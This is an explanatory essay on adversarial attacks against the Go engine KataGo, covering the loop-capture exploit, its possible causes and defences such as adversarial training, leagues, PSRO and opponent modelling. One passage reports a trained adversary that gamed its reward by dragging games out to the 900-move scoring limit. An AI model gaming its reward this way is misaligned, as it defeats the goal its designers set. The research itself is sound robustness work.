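Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. KataGo lost by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

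In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent until late and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In another game on the same page, with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91 per cent at move 248, less than 1 per cent at move 250 and more than 99 per cent at move 254. The estimate fell below 1 per cent at move 266, returned to 99 per cent at move 268 and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move. Some searches may have reached the capture while others stopped a few moves short, where the value network still rated the ring as safe. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

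### How often the attack wins

Training the cyclic-adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2 per cent as many games. Each game took a lot of computation because the team gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, already won 94 per cent of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

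The final version also beats KataGo without the ban on early passes, so it isn't exploiting a side effect of the ban. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at a few hundred visits. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop from 82 to 72 per cent could be chance, but in their other tests the adversary also wins less often as KataGo searches more.

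The adversary partly made up for the extra search by setting deeper traps. Pelrine examined 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits and found the last move in each at which KataGo could still have won. The capture came 8.4 moves later on average, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by the earlier adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

### An amateur beats the adversary

The adversary is a weak player in general. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, played it twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, another page on the team's website. The team also put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

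The team found the non-transitive result it was looking for, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary.

The adversary predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which weakens the comparison. A better model of human play might have won it some more games. Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, because the attack is much weaker even against some other versions of KataGo.

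### Other engines have the same weakness

The team also tried the adversary, without further training, against two other open-source engines built on AlphaZero's design. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. The adversary's search still modelled both engines as KataGo, so many of their replies must have differed from its predictions.

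These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either engine. The rates may also understate how badly the engines judge loops. Wu gave test positions directly to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open-source replication of AlphaZero, and reported that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. He thinks the win rates were lower mainly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. To win, the adversary must first get the engine to build a loop, and the moves that achieve this may differ between engines with different styles.

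### People learn the attack

Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help. The attacker builds a small group and lets the engine surround it, then surrounds the engine's ring of stones and makes its capture certain before the engine defends. The attacker also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring but the bot still had enough points to win. Pelrine then beat the same bot after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones in his 2026 match against KataGo, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts thought top players might need as many as six. Pelrine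 also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used the attack against FineArt and Sai.

In August 2026, Ke Jie, the Chinese professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, described the method in a livestream, saying that people could now beat the strongest engines by pretending to be stupid. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said the trick works even after giving the engine nine stones and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known it. The account is a user-uploaded post, so it is weak evidence for his exact words. His claim about AlphaGo is also hard to check, because DeepMind never released the program.

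Pelrine's games follow a definite plan, in which the bad moves are useful only because they lead the engine to build a loop. The post describes the method as playing messy moves until the engine gets worn down, but the simple programs that played random moves had little success once KataGo had four visits per move.

### Self-play games seldom contain large loops

One explanation is that KataGo's self-play games hardly ever include a large loop in danger. Wu estimates that large loops not already safe for other reasons come up naturally in less than 0.1 per cent of games. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around an eye, are extremely common, and KataGo handles them well.

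The rarity of large loops doesn't fully explain the mistake, because KataGo learned from about 56.6 million games. If one game in 1,000 had a large loop, training would still include 56,600 examples. But the network learns the danger only when the other copy captures a loop. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one loop in 100 could be captured and that the attacking copy does so 5 per cent of the time. Training would then include about 28 games in which the loop was captured and 538 in which a capturable loop survived, so most of these games would reinforce the mistake.

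In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the engine, so it is unlikely to attack a ring that its own value network rates as safe. The attack takes many moves and gives up a lot of territory, so the network probably rates it as losing. KataGo's training includes some random moves and alternative branches, but these short deviations are unlikely to produce a plan that takes more than 100 moves.

The cyclic-adversary learned the loop attack in stages. At about 220 million training steps, it was capturing large groups with few liberties, and most of these groups were not loops. This was enough to beat KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps it was mostly using the loop attack, but it took nearly 500 million steps to start winning consistently against KataGo with search. KataGo therefore also misjudges some large groups that are not loops, although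 search seems to correct those mistakes much more easily.

A shortage of examples explains why training didn't correct the error, but not why the network made this particular one. Most human players also see very few large loops but have no special difficulty with them. To explain the difference, we need to know what KataGo learned from games without large loops.

### A liberty count that goes round in circles

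Wu suggests that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works on almost every group but fails on large loops. In a 2023 forum comment, he said he was more than 70 per cent confident that this, or something much like it, is the main reason for the weakness.

His argument starts from the design of the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbours. Information from further away has to travel one step at a time through many layers. (The network can also use averages over the whole board, but these don't say which liberties belong to which group.)

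The network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the connected stones. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and a total of three arrives from the stones to its east, the network passes a total of four to the west. If the group has branches but no loops, each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route, so this method can count it once.

On a ring of stones, the running total of liberties can return to where it started. In a hypothetical ring of 16 stones with four liberties, the total is four after one clockwise trip. Unless the network keeps track of which liberties it has already counted, it adds the same four on every trip, so the total is 12 after three.

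An error of this size could easily decide a game. Suppose the ring has four liberties, the stones surrounding it have six, and each side is racing to fill the other's. The ring will lose the race, but the network counts 12 liberties for it, evaluates it as winning comfortably, and plays elsewhere. Counting correctly would require a more complicated rule, and Wu thinks training put little pressure on the network to learn one because the simple rule worked in more than 99.9 per cent of games.

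The best evidence for this account comes from editing positions. Wu reports that the misjudgement goes away when he breaks the loop, even if the inner group is still surrounded and the other tactical features stay the same. When another forum user objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside, Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo solves those problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one.

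KataGo doesn't have to count every liberty itself, however, because a hard-coded routine gives the network some liberty counts as input. In Wu's original design, these inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties, so the faulty count would matter mostly for groups with four or more. This may partly explain why the win rate often collapses so late, since a ring that is nearly captured has few enough liberties for the input to show them correctly.

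The edited positions show that closing the loop causes the error, but not that the network counts liberties twice. A network that treated every large closed ring as though it had a safe eye inside would make a similar mistake. Researchers have to look inside the network to distinguish these possibilities.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical boards. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the loop but left the best moves and the fate of every group the same. The score changed by at most one point. The win rate should barely have changed, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

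The team found the clearest difference in layer 26, a little over halfway through the network. The layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In two or three channels, closing the loop changed the numbers across the whole board. No earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. The difference disappeared when the team compared two boards on which the loop was already broken.

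The same channels also changed when KataGo trained on positions with loops, which makes it more likely that they are related to the error. Passing a count around a large ring would take many layers, so a difference that appears late fits Wu's account, but it fits others too. Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may not be the source of the error. The comparison shows where the network's activity differs, and a direct test would be to change those channels and see whether KataGo then evaluates the loop correctly.

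### Would a different network avoid the mistake?

If the step-by-step design of convolutional networks caused the error, a network that connects distant points directly might avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can combine information from anywhere on the board. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

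The team trained the transformer from its own self-play games, so it could not have learned the mistake by copying a convolutional engine. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. They then trained the cyclic-adversary further against it. The new adversary won 78 per cent of games, again by capturing loops, when the transformer had 65,536 visits per move.

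The original cyclic-adversary also won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had trained only against KataGo. Its win rate against ELF OpenGo was similar. The transformer misjudged loops even on boards as small as 11×11, where information has less distance to travel.

This is strong evidence that an engine can have the weakness without a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play training is a likely remaining cause. They suggest that an engine may explore too little if its only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way, and that it may settle on a way of judging groups that fails on loops.

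I'd put less weight on the second step than on the first.

The transformer and KataGo share more than self-play, so ruling out convolution as a necessary cause doesn't show that self-play is the cause. Both are neural networks trained on data in which large loops are rare. A transformer can connect distant points directly, but training doesn't force it to, and it could learn a shortcut that fails on the same positions. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning more generally could be the cause, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

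Convolution could still make the mistake easier to learn. Tseng and colleagues mention a network by Wu and colleagues (2024, a different Wu) that combines convolution with a transformer. It did better than a convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions but still got some wrong. David Wu's more general claim, that a network learns a simple rule because the exceptions are too rare to correct it, holds up better than the rest of his account.

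### Does KataGo mispredict its opponent or misjudge the position?

Ke Jie explained the attack by saying that the engine doesn't know what its opponent is doing. This could mean that KataGo mispredicts its opponent's moves, or that it misjudges the position and would do so whoever was playing. A better model of the opponent would fix the first problem but might leave the second.

KataGo probably predicts many of the adversary's moves badly, since a copy of KataGo would not open so poorly. But failing to predict the early moves does not hurt KataGo, because they are bad moves and it correctly evaluates them as giving it a large lead.

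The error that loses the game comes later. In the wins that Pelrine examined, KataGo's last chance to save the game came several moves before the capture, but its estimated win rate often stayed above 99 per cent until just before the end. For part of that time, the position was already lost against any opponent who could finish the capture, as many amateurs could, so 99 per cent was not an accurate forecast of the result under perfect play.

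The edited boards support the same conclusion. The opponent and the best moves are the same on both boards of a pair, but closing the loop greatly changes the evaluation. The team ran these comparisons without search, so the error can't come from a search that followed the wrong replies.

Wang and colleagues also mention an experiment by Lan and colleagues (2022) that doesn't involve an opponent's reply. Adding two carefully chosen moves to a board made KataGo play badly with fewer than 50 visits, even though its win rate at 800 visits barely changed. The added moves made it look as though KataGo had just chosen a poor move itself, which an attacker could not arrange in a real game. The result is therefore of little use for beating KataGo, but it shows that an unfamiliar input can be enough to make it play badly.

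Evidence from very long searches is harder to interpret. Pelrine took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight. The team then gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

Even a search of a billion visits can give very few to a capture that takes several moves. If the value network rates all the replies equally, each gets visits roughly in proportion to its prior. If the adversary needs four moves in a row that each have a prior of 1 per cent, only about 10 of the billion visits would follow the whole sequence, ignoring KataGo's own choices in between. With priors of 10 per cent, about 100,000 would. Low priors could therefore help to hide the capture, and measuring the priors KataGo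 gives these moves would show by how much.

The two errors are connected because KataGo uses one network for both sides. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search favours neither KataGo's moves to defend it nor the opponent's moves to attack it. The assumption that the opponent plays like KataGo doesn't create the misjudgement during the game, but it makes the misjudgement harder for search to correct.

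The adversary's own losses give a clearer example of misprediction. Pelrine looked at ten games the adversary lost to KataGo. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the stones. In some of these cases, the adversary had modelled KataGo as playing without search, so it predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended and delayed the capture. A better opponent model fixed this mistake: when the team had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move.

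### How correct predictions can lead to a wrong value

Self-play can produce the misjudgement even if KataGo predicts its training opponent perfectly. Suppose one copy has a ring that the other could capture. Both rate the ring as safe, so the owner predicts no attack and the other copy doesn't attack. The owner wins, and the training data match both the predicted moves and the predicted result. The value estimate is accurate for a game between copies but wrong under perfect play, like the +0.98 estimate for the trap that the copies usually fail to refute.

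The network could also be wrong about how its own copies would play. If training contains almost no rings in danger, the network has to extend a rule learned from other groups, and its prediction may not match what the copies would do from that position.

At least some of KataGo's old estimates for positions with loops were probably wrong even as forecasts of games between copies of the network. When KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of self-play games from positions with loops already on the board, Wu saw the network's predictions change dramatically within two months. If copies had finished those games as the old network predicted, training on the results would have changed its predictions little. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wu's additions seem to have included hints about the right moves in some positions, and the copies may have needed those hints to find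 the captures.

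## Training against opponents other than the current self

KataGo misjudges large loops of stones partly because its copies hardly ever capture one in training. Its developers could make these captures more common by starting some self-play games from unusual positions, or by having KataGo play against something other than a copy of itself. A different opponent usually leads to new positions too, because it steers the game into ones that a copy would avoid.

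### Starting games from loops

In December 2022, according to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. They added more positions as Go players online found other kinds of loop, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

Eight games in 10,000 is close to Wu's upper estimate for how often large loops arise naturally. But a natural loop is seldom in danger, whereas in these games the attack is already under way, so the copies only have to finish or stop it rather than find a plan that takes more than 100 moves.

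When one copy of KataGo captures the ring, training lowers the network's evaluation of the ring owner's position and raises the priors of the capturing moves. Because KataGo uses the same network for both sides, its search also gives those moves more weight on the opponent's turns. The search still models the opponent as playing the way KataGo does, but KataGo's own play now includes the attack.

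*Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack team's website, covers a network from May 2023, after five months of these games. Without search, this network beat the original cyclic-adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, whereas the 2022 network had lost every game. The team then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps, about a third as long as its original training. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured loops, but built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

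Tseng and colleagues later retrained the adversary against two newer networks:

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rising percentages don't show that KataGo became easier to attack. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35 per cent of games, while the one trained against the December network itself won 27 per cent. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December adversary had settled by chance on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

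KataGo does learn to stop a particular attack. In February 2024, its developers added positions from the December attacker's games to its training, and by May that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent. The drop was faster than when the developers first added positions with loops, so the earlier training may have helped. But retraining an older adversary against the May network took only 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training up to that point.

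### The gift attack

One new adversary won with a "gift attack" instead of a loop. In this attack, KataGo adds a stone to one of its own, making a pair that the adversary captures with a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board as it was before KataGo added its stone, and most versions of Go's rules forbid recreating an earlier position, a restriction called superko. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that the exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life.

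This adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits are enough for that network to play better than any human. The adversary did worse than the loop attacks when KataGo searched more. KataGo's mistake is odd because it trained under superko and has an input that marks the forbidden moves. The exchange wouldn't have helped KataGo even if it could have recaptured.

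Tseng and colleagues found the attack by starting from an early version of the cyclic-adversary that had not yet learned to capture loops, so that it would explore more widely. Wu's account of how KataGo miscounts liberties on a ring doesn't explain this mistake. Self-play evidently left at least one other gap, and the developers had no reason to write starting positions for it until someone found it.

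Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, which suggests that the training on loops had not created the weakness. The gift-adversary seldom beat those networks, probably because it had learned how to lead only one particular network into such positions. After the developers added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 games it played against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

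### KataGo's networks since May 2024

I found no published test of a later KataGo network against old or newly trained adversaries. In May 2024, KataGo was already starting to release larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test because their modified software couldn't run them.

In 2026 KataGo switched to a transformer design. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a note to the company's customers, reports significantly stronger analysis at the same number of visits and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are a seller's claims about ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues' 2024 transformer also lost to loop attacks, so the new design alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone. But that transformer had trained only on ordinary self-play. If the new network's training included games that started from loops, it may do better against these attacks, though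 testing this would require training a new adversary against it.

### Collecting positions automatically

Hand-written positions help only with weaknesses that people already know about. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes Go-Exploit, a program that instead collects its own starting positions in an archive as it plays. It starts some self-play games from the empty board and the rest from a position drawn at random from the archive. In one version the archive holds positions that occurred in earlier games, and in another it holds positions visited during search, including ones that were never played.

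Trudeau and Bowling tested this on Connect Four and 9×9 Go. At the end of training on 9×9 Go, the four variants of Go-Exploit won between 64 and 67 per cent of their games against a standard AlphaZero program with the same number of training steps. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so the program finished about twice as many and had twice as many results to learn from. The value network's average squared error on positions from complete games also fell, from 0.293 to between 0.214 and 0.241. KataGo's developers used a similar idea. According to *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, they trained a network for several months on 9×9 games from a wide range of starting positions, and it became much stronger than the main networks on that board.

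Trudeau and Bowling designed Go-Exploit to speed up learning and didn't test it against an adversary. There is reason to doubt that it would find the loop attack, because its archive contains only positions that copies of the engine reach or consider. It draws from them with equal probability, so a position that comes up once in a million is still drawn about once in a million. The games that follow are also between copies, so the engine can get better at predicting their results and still misjudge the result under perfect play. Trudeau and Bowling propose trying other ways of choosing positions. A rule that favoured surprising positions might do more to correct a blind spot than a larger archive would.

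### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo directly against adversaries. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic-adversary, and repeated two steps nine times. In the first, they trained KataGo with 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the second, they froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it was winning again or had used up its allotted computing time.

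KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play, but only from its own moves in games against the adversary. Those games, 18 per cent of the total, therefore supplied about 10 per cent of the training data for the policy network. They taught KataGo to answer the adversary's moves but not to predict them. When it searched, it still took the opponent's replies from its own policy network.

The value network changed more. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a large loop appears in one self-play game in 1,000 and in every game against the adversary. Out of 10,000 training games, 8,200 are self-play, and about 8 of those contain a large loop. The other 1,800 are against the adversary, and all of them contain one. KataGo has no input for who is playing, but nearly all boards with a large loop come from games against the adversary. On those boards, the value network learns to predict the results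 of games against the adversary, while on ordinary boards it still predicts the results of games between copies of KataGo.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games with 256 visits against the previous round's adversary, though it seldom reached 100. But after the ninth round of defence, the last adversary still won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

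With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo could generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary could generally beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. The two sides therefore did not cycle back to strategies that had already been beaten, as players sometimes do in theory and in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo probably kept beating old adversaries because its training data still included the games from every previous round. The adversary's old games were dropped from its data each round, so its success suggests that a new attack tends to work on older defences without extra practice.

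The training made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66 per cent of games against the version from the ninth round. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss, and were more willing to accept it than KataGo's developers. To simplify the work, they had also turned off several features of KataGo's normal training, including handicap games and the random branches that add variety. This could explain some of the lost strength and perhaps some of the remaining weakness.

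### Learning one loop at a time

All nine adversaries won by capturing a loop, but the loops differed in size and position, and especially in the group of stones inside them. The inner group was very large in the second round, but by the ninth it had become a small diamond surrounded by a square of KataGo's stones. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can save the loop each time by capturing the inner group first, but KataGo had to learn many of the variations separately.

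To test the final version against an attack developed separately from its training, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from the early starting point, which predates the loop attack, without playing it against the versions from the first eight rounds. This atari-adversary still learned to capture loops, but it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that they have one liberty left and the opponent can capture them on the next move. It then threatens to cut KataGo's loop in two. KataGo could save the loop by capturing one of the stones in atari, but it connects the loop instead, which fills its own last liberty, and loses the whole loop.

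The atari-adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended engine. It won 13 per cent with no search of its own. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4 per cent, and further training no longer helped. Another adversary, which started from the finished cyclic-adversary, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and also failed when KataGo searched much more. By contrast, once the original cyclic-adversary could beat the undefended KataGo at low visits, it soon won at high ones.

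The nine rounds of training did teach KataGo something that carries over to unfamiliar loops. Its initial evaluation of them is still often wrong, but a longer search can now correct some errors that it previously couldn't. KataGo did not learn a general rule about loops, since that would also have stopped the atari-adversary at 512 visits.

The 4 per cent understates the defended engine's weakness at 4,096 visits, since the ninth-round adversary won 59 per cent of its games against the same engine with the same search. Low win rates were also misleading during the nine rounds. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets, so those versions of KataGo looked almost safe, but the ninth-round adversary later beat all three versions, even when they searched at length.

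In the forum discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, gwern suspects that the gift and atari attacks delay the disaster just long enough that the network fails to detect it and the search never explores that far. Wu, KataGo's developer, replies that the atari attack still targets a loop, and he gives little weight to the exact variant an adversary uses. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that misjudges loops will also need a deeper search to find the capture.

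### Why finding attacks cost so much

Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train KataGo to resist them.

The defender, KataGo, has the easier problem because its opponent is fixed and follows one plan. KataGo can already play Go, so it only needs to learn which of its evaluations to change. The adversary has to discover a plan that works, and each doubling of KataGo's visits makes the training games much slower to produce. In round four, the team started with too much search and later estimated that this had wasted 420 GPU-days.

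An adversary may also learn something other than how to win. During training, the gift-adversary began to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59 per cent of its games ended this way. The adversary stopped doing this only after Tseng and colleagues counted such games as worse than any normal loss.

The compute needed to train adversaries also weakened the defence. From the sixth round on, the team no longer expected to reach high visits and limited the training of most adversaries, so the later versions of KataGo practised against opponents that posed little threat. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, since defending against each one takes little compute. They would first need a way to find attacks with less compute, or an engine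 that learns more from each attack.

### Leagues and response oracles

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, using a league of current agents and frozen copies of past ones. The main agents played against themselves and the rest of the league, with more games against the opponents that gave them trouble. Other agents, called exploiters, searched for weaknesses during training by learning to beat the main agents or to find a strategy that beat the league as a whole. When an exploiter succeeded, a frozen copy of it stayed in the league as an opponent for the main agents.

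An exploiter that targets a main agent does much the same job as the adversary in victim-play. A league makes an agent less likely to forget how to beat an old strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that the exploiters will find every weakness or that the main agents will reach minimax play.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, can offer a guarantee under strict conditions. The method keeps a collection of strategies, plays them all against each other and works out the best way to mix them, usually by finding a Nash equilibrium of the table of results. It then trains a new strategy as a best response to that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats the process.

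In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that begins with rock gains paper, because paper beats rock. With only those two available, the best mixture is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. The best mixture of all three plays each a third of the time, which is perfect play, so the process stops.

The amateur, the cyclic-adversary and KataGo form a similar cycle, in which each beats the next and KataGo beats the amateur. If these results were certain and there were no other players, the best mixture would again be a third of each. PSRO would then train a new player against that mixture, and an engine as good as KataGo that also protected its loops of stones would do very well.

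PSRO ends in minimax play in any finite zero-sum game if every best response is exact, though it may have to add every strategy in the game first. For Go, each response would come from a neural network trained for a limited time. If that training failed to find the loop attack, PSRO could stop without fixing the weakness.

Over the nine rounds, an attack took 568 GPU-days on average. A hundred would take nearly 57,000, more than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024. The results suggest that better mixing wouldn't have helped much, because PSRO's mixture protects against forgetting, and KataGo lost because the next attack was new, not because it had forgotten the earlier ones.

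### DeepNash and its successor in Stratego

DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022, takes a different approach to the same problem. It plays Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and hides their ranks from the other. Its opponent in training is still its current self, but it learns by a different rule. In games with hidden information, a player who keeps adjusting to its latest self tends to circle round the equilibrium instead of approaching it. DeepNash dampens the circling by charging each player for moving away from a reference strategy. For a move a, the charge is

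η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where π(a) is how often the current strategy plays the move, π_ref(a) is how often the reference does, and η sets the strength of the charge. The player also gains whatever its opponent is charged, which keeps the game zero-sum. If the reference plays rock a third of the time, the current strategy plays it 60 per cent of the time and η is 0.2, choosing rock costs about 0.12. Once the strategy settles down, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In theory the successive references approach a Nash equilibrium. With a neural network and finite training, this is an approximation without a guarantee.

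Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's method might find strategies like the loop attack during training and teach the engine to counter them. I have found no published attempt to use either method, or a league, on a Go engine of KataGo's strength. I expect DeepNash's method to help less than a population of attackers would, because it was designed to stop training from cycling through the same strategies, and KataGo's trouble with loops seems to come from positions missing from its training. Keeping the players closer to a varied reference strategy would add some unusual moves, but probably not 100 that form a coherent plan.

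Research on Stratego has since moved closer to plain self-play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which trains against its current self with no league or exploiters. During training, a penalty pulls its moves towards random play. The penalty starts strong and weakens as the learning steps get smaller. When the team weakened the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly but became predictable and was often easy to exploit. The main training took a week on 16 graphics processors and cost about a five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's.

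Ataraxos relies on the copy assumption more heavily than a Go engine does, because it also has to guess what the opponent is hiding. A separate network, trained on Ataraxos's own games, makes this guess. The search then plays out possible moves with Ataraxos's policy on both sides. Sokota and colleagues point out that the resulting values are estimates for self-play, whoever the real opponent is. In one experiment, they replaced the program's learned starting arrangements with random ones during training. The program became weaker, partly because it had learned bad assumptions about where opponents put their pieces.

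It still beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for a weakness, and was paid for every win or draw. A similar result comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

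These matches show that an engine can assume its opponent is a copy of itself and still beat the best people, even with hidden information. They are much weaker evidence that nobody could exploit it. Twenty games give a human expert little time to find a flaw, and the cyclic adversary needed hundreds of millions of training steps to learn to beat KataGo reliably.

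## Search with a separate model of the opponent

Training against adversaries changed KataGo's networks, but its search still used them to predict the opponent's replies. An engine could instead keep two sets of predictions, one for itself and one for its opponent. Researchers tried this in the early 1990s because ordinary game programs of the time also assumed that the opponent would choose moves as they did.

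### Two evaluations in one tree

A chess or draughts program of that period looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, and worked backwards by minimax. It used its own scores to choose the opponent's moves, which amounts to assuming that the opponent judges every position exactly as the program does. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M* Algorithm*, point out that such a program plays the same way against a novice as against an expert.

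In 1993, Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa and a team in Maastricht found the same alternative. *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search* (Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues, 1993) assumes that the engine knows how its opponent evaluates positions and can therefore anticipate the opponent's errors.

Suppose the engine can play L or R, and the opponent has two replies to each. Each number here measures how good the result is for the engine, so the opponent picks the reply it gives the lowest number.

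| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Engine's rating | Opponent's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | first | 4 | 4 |
| L | second | 6 | 6 |
| R | first | 8 | 1 |
| R | second | 2 | 5 |

Minimax predicts that the opponent will answer R with the second reply, worth 2, so it chooses L, worth 4. Opponent-model search predicts the first reply to R, because the opponent rates it at 1, so it chooses R, worth 8.

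The search keeps two values for each position s, the engine's v(s) and the opponent's w(s). On the engine's turn, v(s) is the largest v among the positions the engine can move to. On the opponent's turn, the search finds the reply with the smallest w and sets v(s) to the v of the resulting position. It computes w by ordinary minimax with the opponent's evaluation function. The modelled opponent therefore makes the copy assumption itself, since it assumes the engine shares its evaluation.

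If the opponent actually rates positions as the engine does, R yields only 2. Let q be the chance that the model is right. R is better on average when

8q + 2(1 − q) > 4,

or when q is above one third. Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik, in *Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*, build this kind of uncertainty into the search by giving the engine several possible opponents instead of one. Each has its own evaluation function and a probability.

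### When the engine is the one who is wrong

The calculation treats the engine's ratings as correct, but in a real game they are estimates, and the opponent's could be more accurate. If the first reply to R is really worth 1, as the opponent believes, the engine predicts the reply correctly but still gets only 1, when L would have given it 4.

In *Searching with Opponent Models*, Donkers (2003) objects to calling the opponent's choice an error unless the engine knows the exact value of the position. In *Opponent-Model Search in Bao*, a related study of an East African board game, Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk argue that the engine needs good predictions of the opponent's moves and good estimates of the positions they lead to.

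Search with a separate opponent model is optimistic compared with minimax, which assumes the opponent will choose the reply that the engine rates as worst for itself. Replacing that reply with any other predicted reply can only raise the engine's estimate or leave it the same. If the engine mistakes a strong predicted reply for a blunder, it will steer towards the position where the opponent can play it.

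### Models inside models

An opponent may have its own model of the engine. Carmel and Markovitch's M* algorithm allows for this by defining a player as a strategy together with a model of the opponent, where the model is itself a player. M* is minimax when there is no separate model and opponent-model search when there is one. With two, it also uses the engine's model of the opponent's model of the engine. Models can be nested further, and the innermost player uses plain minimax.

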